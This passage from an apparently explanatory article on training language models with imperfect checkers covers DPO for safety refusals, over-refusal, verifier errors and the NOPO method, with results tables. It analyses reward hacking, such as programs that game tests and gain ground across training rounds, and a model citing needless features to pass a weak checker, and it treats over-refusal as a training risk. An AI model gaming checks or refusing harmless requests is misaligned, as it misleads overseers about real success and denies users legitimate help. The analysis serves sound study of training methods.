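| Followed by DPO with the dataset's rejected responses | 80.7% |
| Followed by DPO with one of the model's own responses as the worse one | 82.3% |
| Followed by DPO with sixteen of the model's own responses | 85.5% |

In the last two rows, no one labelled the worse responses. The method used an embedding model, which measures similarity between texts, to exclude the responses most like the preferred one, and treated the rest as bad. Liu, Song and colleagues argue that this suits safety because good responses to a harmful request are mostly similar refusals, while bad ones vary widely.

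The 40-point gap is large, but the DPO models also trained for longer. A fairer baseline would have been given the same amount of additional training, on imitation. Win rates also don't measure *over-refusal* (refusing harmless requests).

Either approach can cause over-refusal if every training prompt is harmful and the checker accepts any refusal, because a model that refuses everything then gets a perfect score. Filtered imitation trains the model to copy refusals, while push-down updates make it less likely to comply. DPO might go further, since it has no target to stop at, as the experiment with section headings showed. But it can make refusals less likely through likelihood displacement. A developer can counter over-refusal under either approach by adding harmless prompts and counting refusals of them as failures. It is unclear which approach causes more over-refusal when both use the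 same prompts.

### Random and systematic label errors

A checker can make two kinds of error. It can accept a bad output, which is a false success, or reject a good one, which is a false failure. Let $a$ be the probability that it accepts a bad output and $b$ the probability that it rejects a good one. If these errors are random, the checker's acceptance rate is

$$v=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

where $p$ is the true pass rate. With fresh samples and a constant baseline, the average update follows the gradient of $v$, which is $(1-a-b)$ times the gradient of $p$. As long as $a+b<1$, random errors make the average update smaller but do not change its direction, whether training uses successes, failures or both.

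This holds even when much of the training data is wrong. If $p=0.1$, $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, then 47% of the outputs that filtering keeps are wrong. But 90% were wrong before filtering, so imitating the kept outputs still improves the model.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are honest and correct, 1% game the tests, and the rest fail. If the checker accepts all the honest and gamed programs, the gamed ones make up 9% of the kept data. If it instead rejects a fifth of the honest programs, perhaps because they run too slowly, each round of filtered imitation multiplies the ratio of gamed to honest programs by 1.25. After ten rounds, gamed programs would make up nearly half of the two groups combined. Reinforcement learning on the same labels also rewards gaming.

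The reward would keep rising throughout. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone, even with every output, probability and gradient, because the same record fits different answers about which accepted outputs are correct. The developer needs outside information, such as hidden tests or a human audit.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. Training with an exact checker raised the true score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 over two runs. With a weaker checker, which tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model was citing eight features late in training where three would have been enough. Accepting solutions with spurious steps is a milder case of the same error.

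A good output mislabelled as a failure has less effect under filtered imitation than under push-down training on stored data. Filtering removes the output from the training set, so its probability falls only because other outputs become more likely. A push-down update lowers its probability directly, and repeated updates can keep lowering it, along with the probability of similar good outputs.

### Checks that can refute but not confirm

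Many checks that are easy to run make mostly one kind of error. A program that fails a valid unit test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may also be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this for outputs from Qwen3-4B before training.

| Benchmark | Check | Rejected outputs that are wrong | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs that the check rejects |
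|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and domain rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model looks for errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Their method, NOPO, trains only on rejected outputs. For a group of $G$ outputs with $c$ accepted, it minimises

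$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NOPO}}=\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\,r_i=0}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta s_i}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The sum runs over the rejected outputs, and $s_i$ is each one's log-ratio to the reference model. The term inside the sum is the NPO loss, so the push fades as a failure becomes less likely. The factor $c/G$ weakens the push when few outputs pass and removes it when none do, because the freed probability would then probably go to other failures. With 16 outputs, the total weight on failures is 0.25 if eight pass but only 0.06 if one passes.

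Xu, He and colleagues say that this avoids directly reinforcing false successes. It still reinforces them indirectly. At the first step on fresh samples, where every log-ratio is zero, the average update for a prompt is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,v\,\nabla v$$

This raises the checker's acceptance rate $v$, including the part due to false successes. For a single prompt, GRPO's average update initially has the same direction. NOPO's advantage more likely comes from preserving variety, because it does not single out the accepted outputs that happened to be sampled.

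The results fit this explanation. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved with 1, 16 and 512 attempts. W-Reinforce, Zhu and colleagues' method, gives successes only a small weight.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 | CodeContests, 16 | CodeContests, 512 | LiveCodeBench, 1 | LiveCodeBench, 16 | LiveCodeBench, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
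| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| W-Reinforce | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

NOPO does better than GRPO when the model gets many attempts at each problem, with an average pass@16 of 52.9% over all five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. With one attempt, GRPO is clearly better, even though at the start of training at least a fifth of the accepted outputs it learned from were wrong. After training on CodeContests, NOPO also did better on three other coding benchmarks, averaging 29.5% compared with 23.3% for GRPO, which scored slightly below the untrained model.

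However, it is hard to pick the correct answer out of sixteen when the available check cannot confirm that an answer is correct. On TACO, before training, nearly two-thirds of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. The experiments lack a filtered imitation baseline, so they do not show how much worse imitating the accepted outputs would be. NOPO did worse than GRPO in only one of the ten comparisons, on OlympiadBench with the 8-billion-parameter model, where the check rejected only 9% of wrong answers and so left few failures to learn from.

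### Checks that can confirm but not refute

The reverse case, where success labels are reliable but failure labels are not, favours filtering. A formal proof that Lean accepts is valid, but one that exceeds the time limit may be valid too. Similarly, if answers to the egg problem must match the exact text "34", the correct answer "thirty-four" will be marked as a failure.

Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones. When 10% of the model's answers are right, about 5% of the rejected answers are right. When 90% are right, that share rises to 82%. As the model improves, training that makes rejected answers less likely therefore penalizes more and more right answers, while training only on accepted answers still uses only right ones.

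Filtering doesn't fully protect outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. If the checker always rejects answers written in words, the model will gradually stop writing them, because only numerals enter the training data. This hardly matters for the egg problem, but if the checker rejected answers for admitting uncertainty, filtered imitation would train the model to sound confident.
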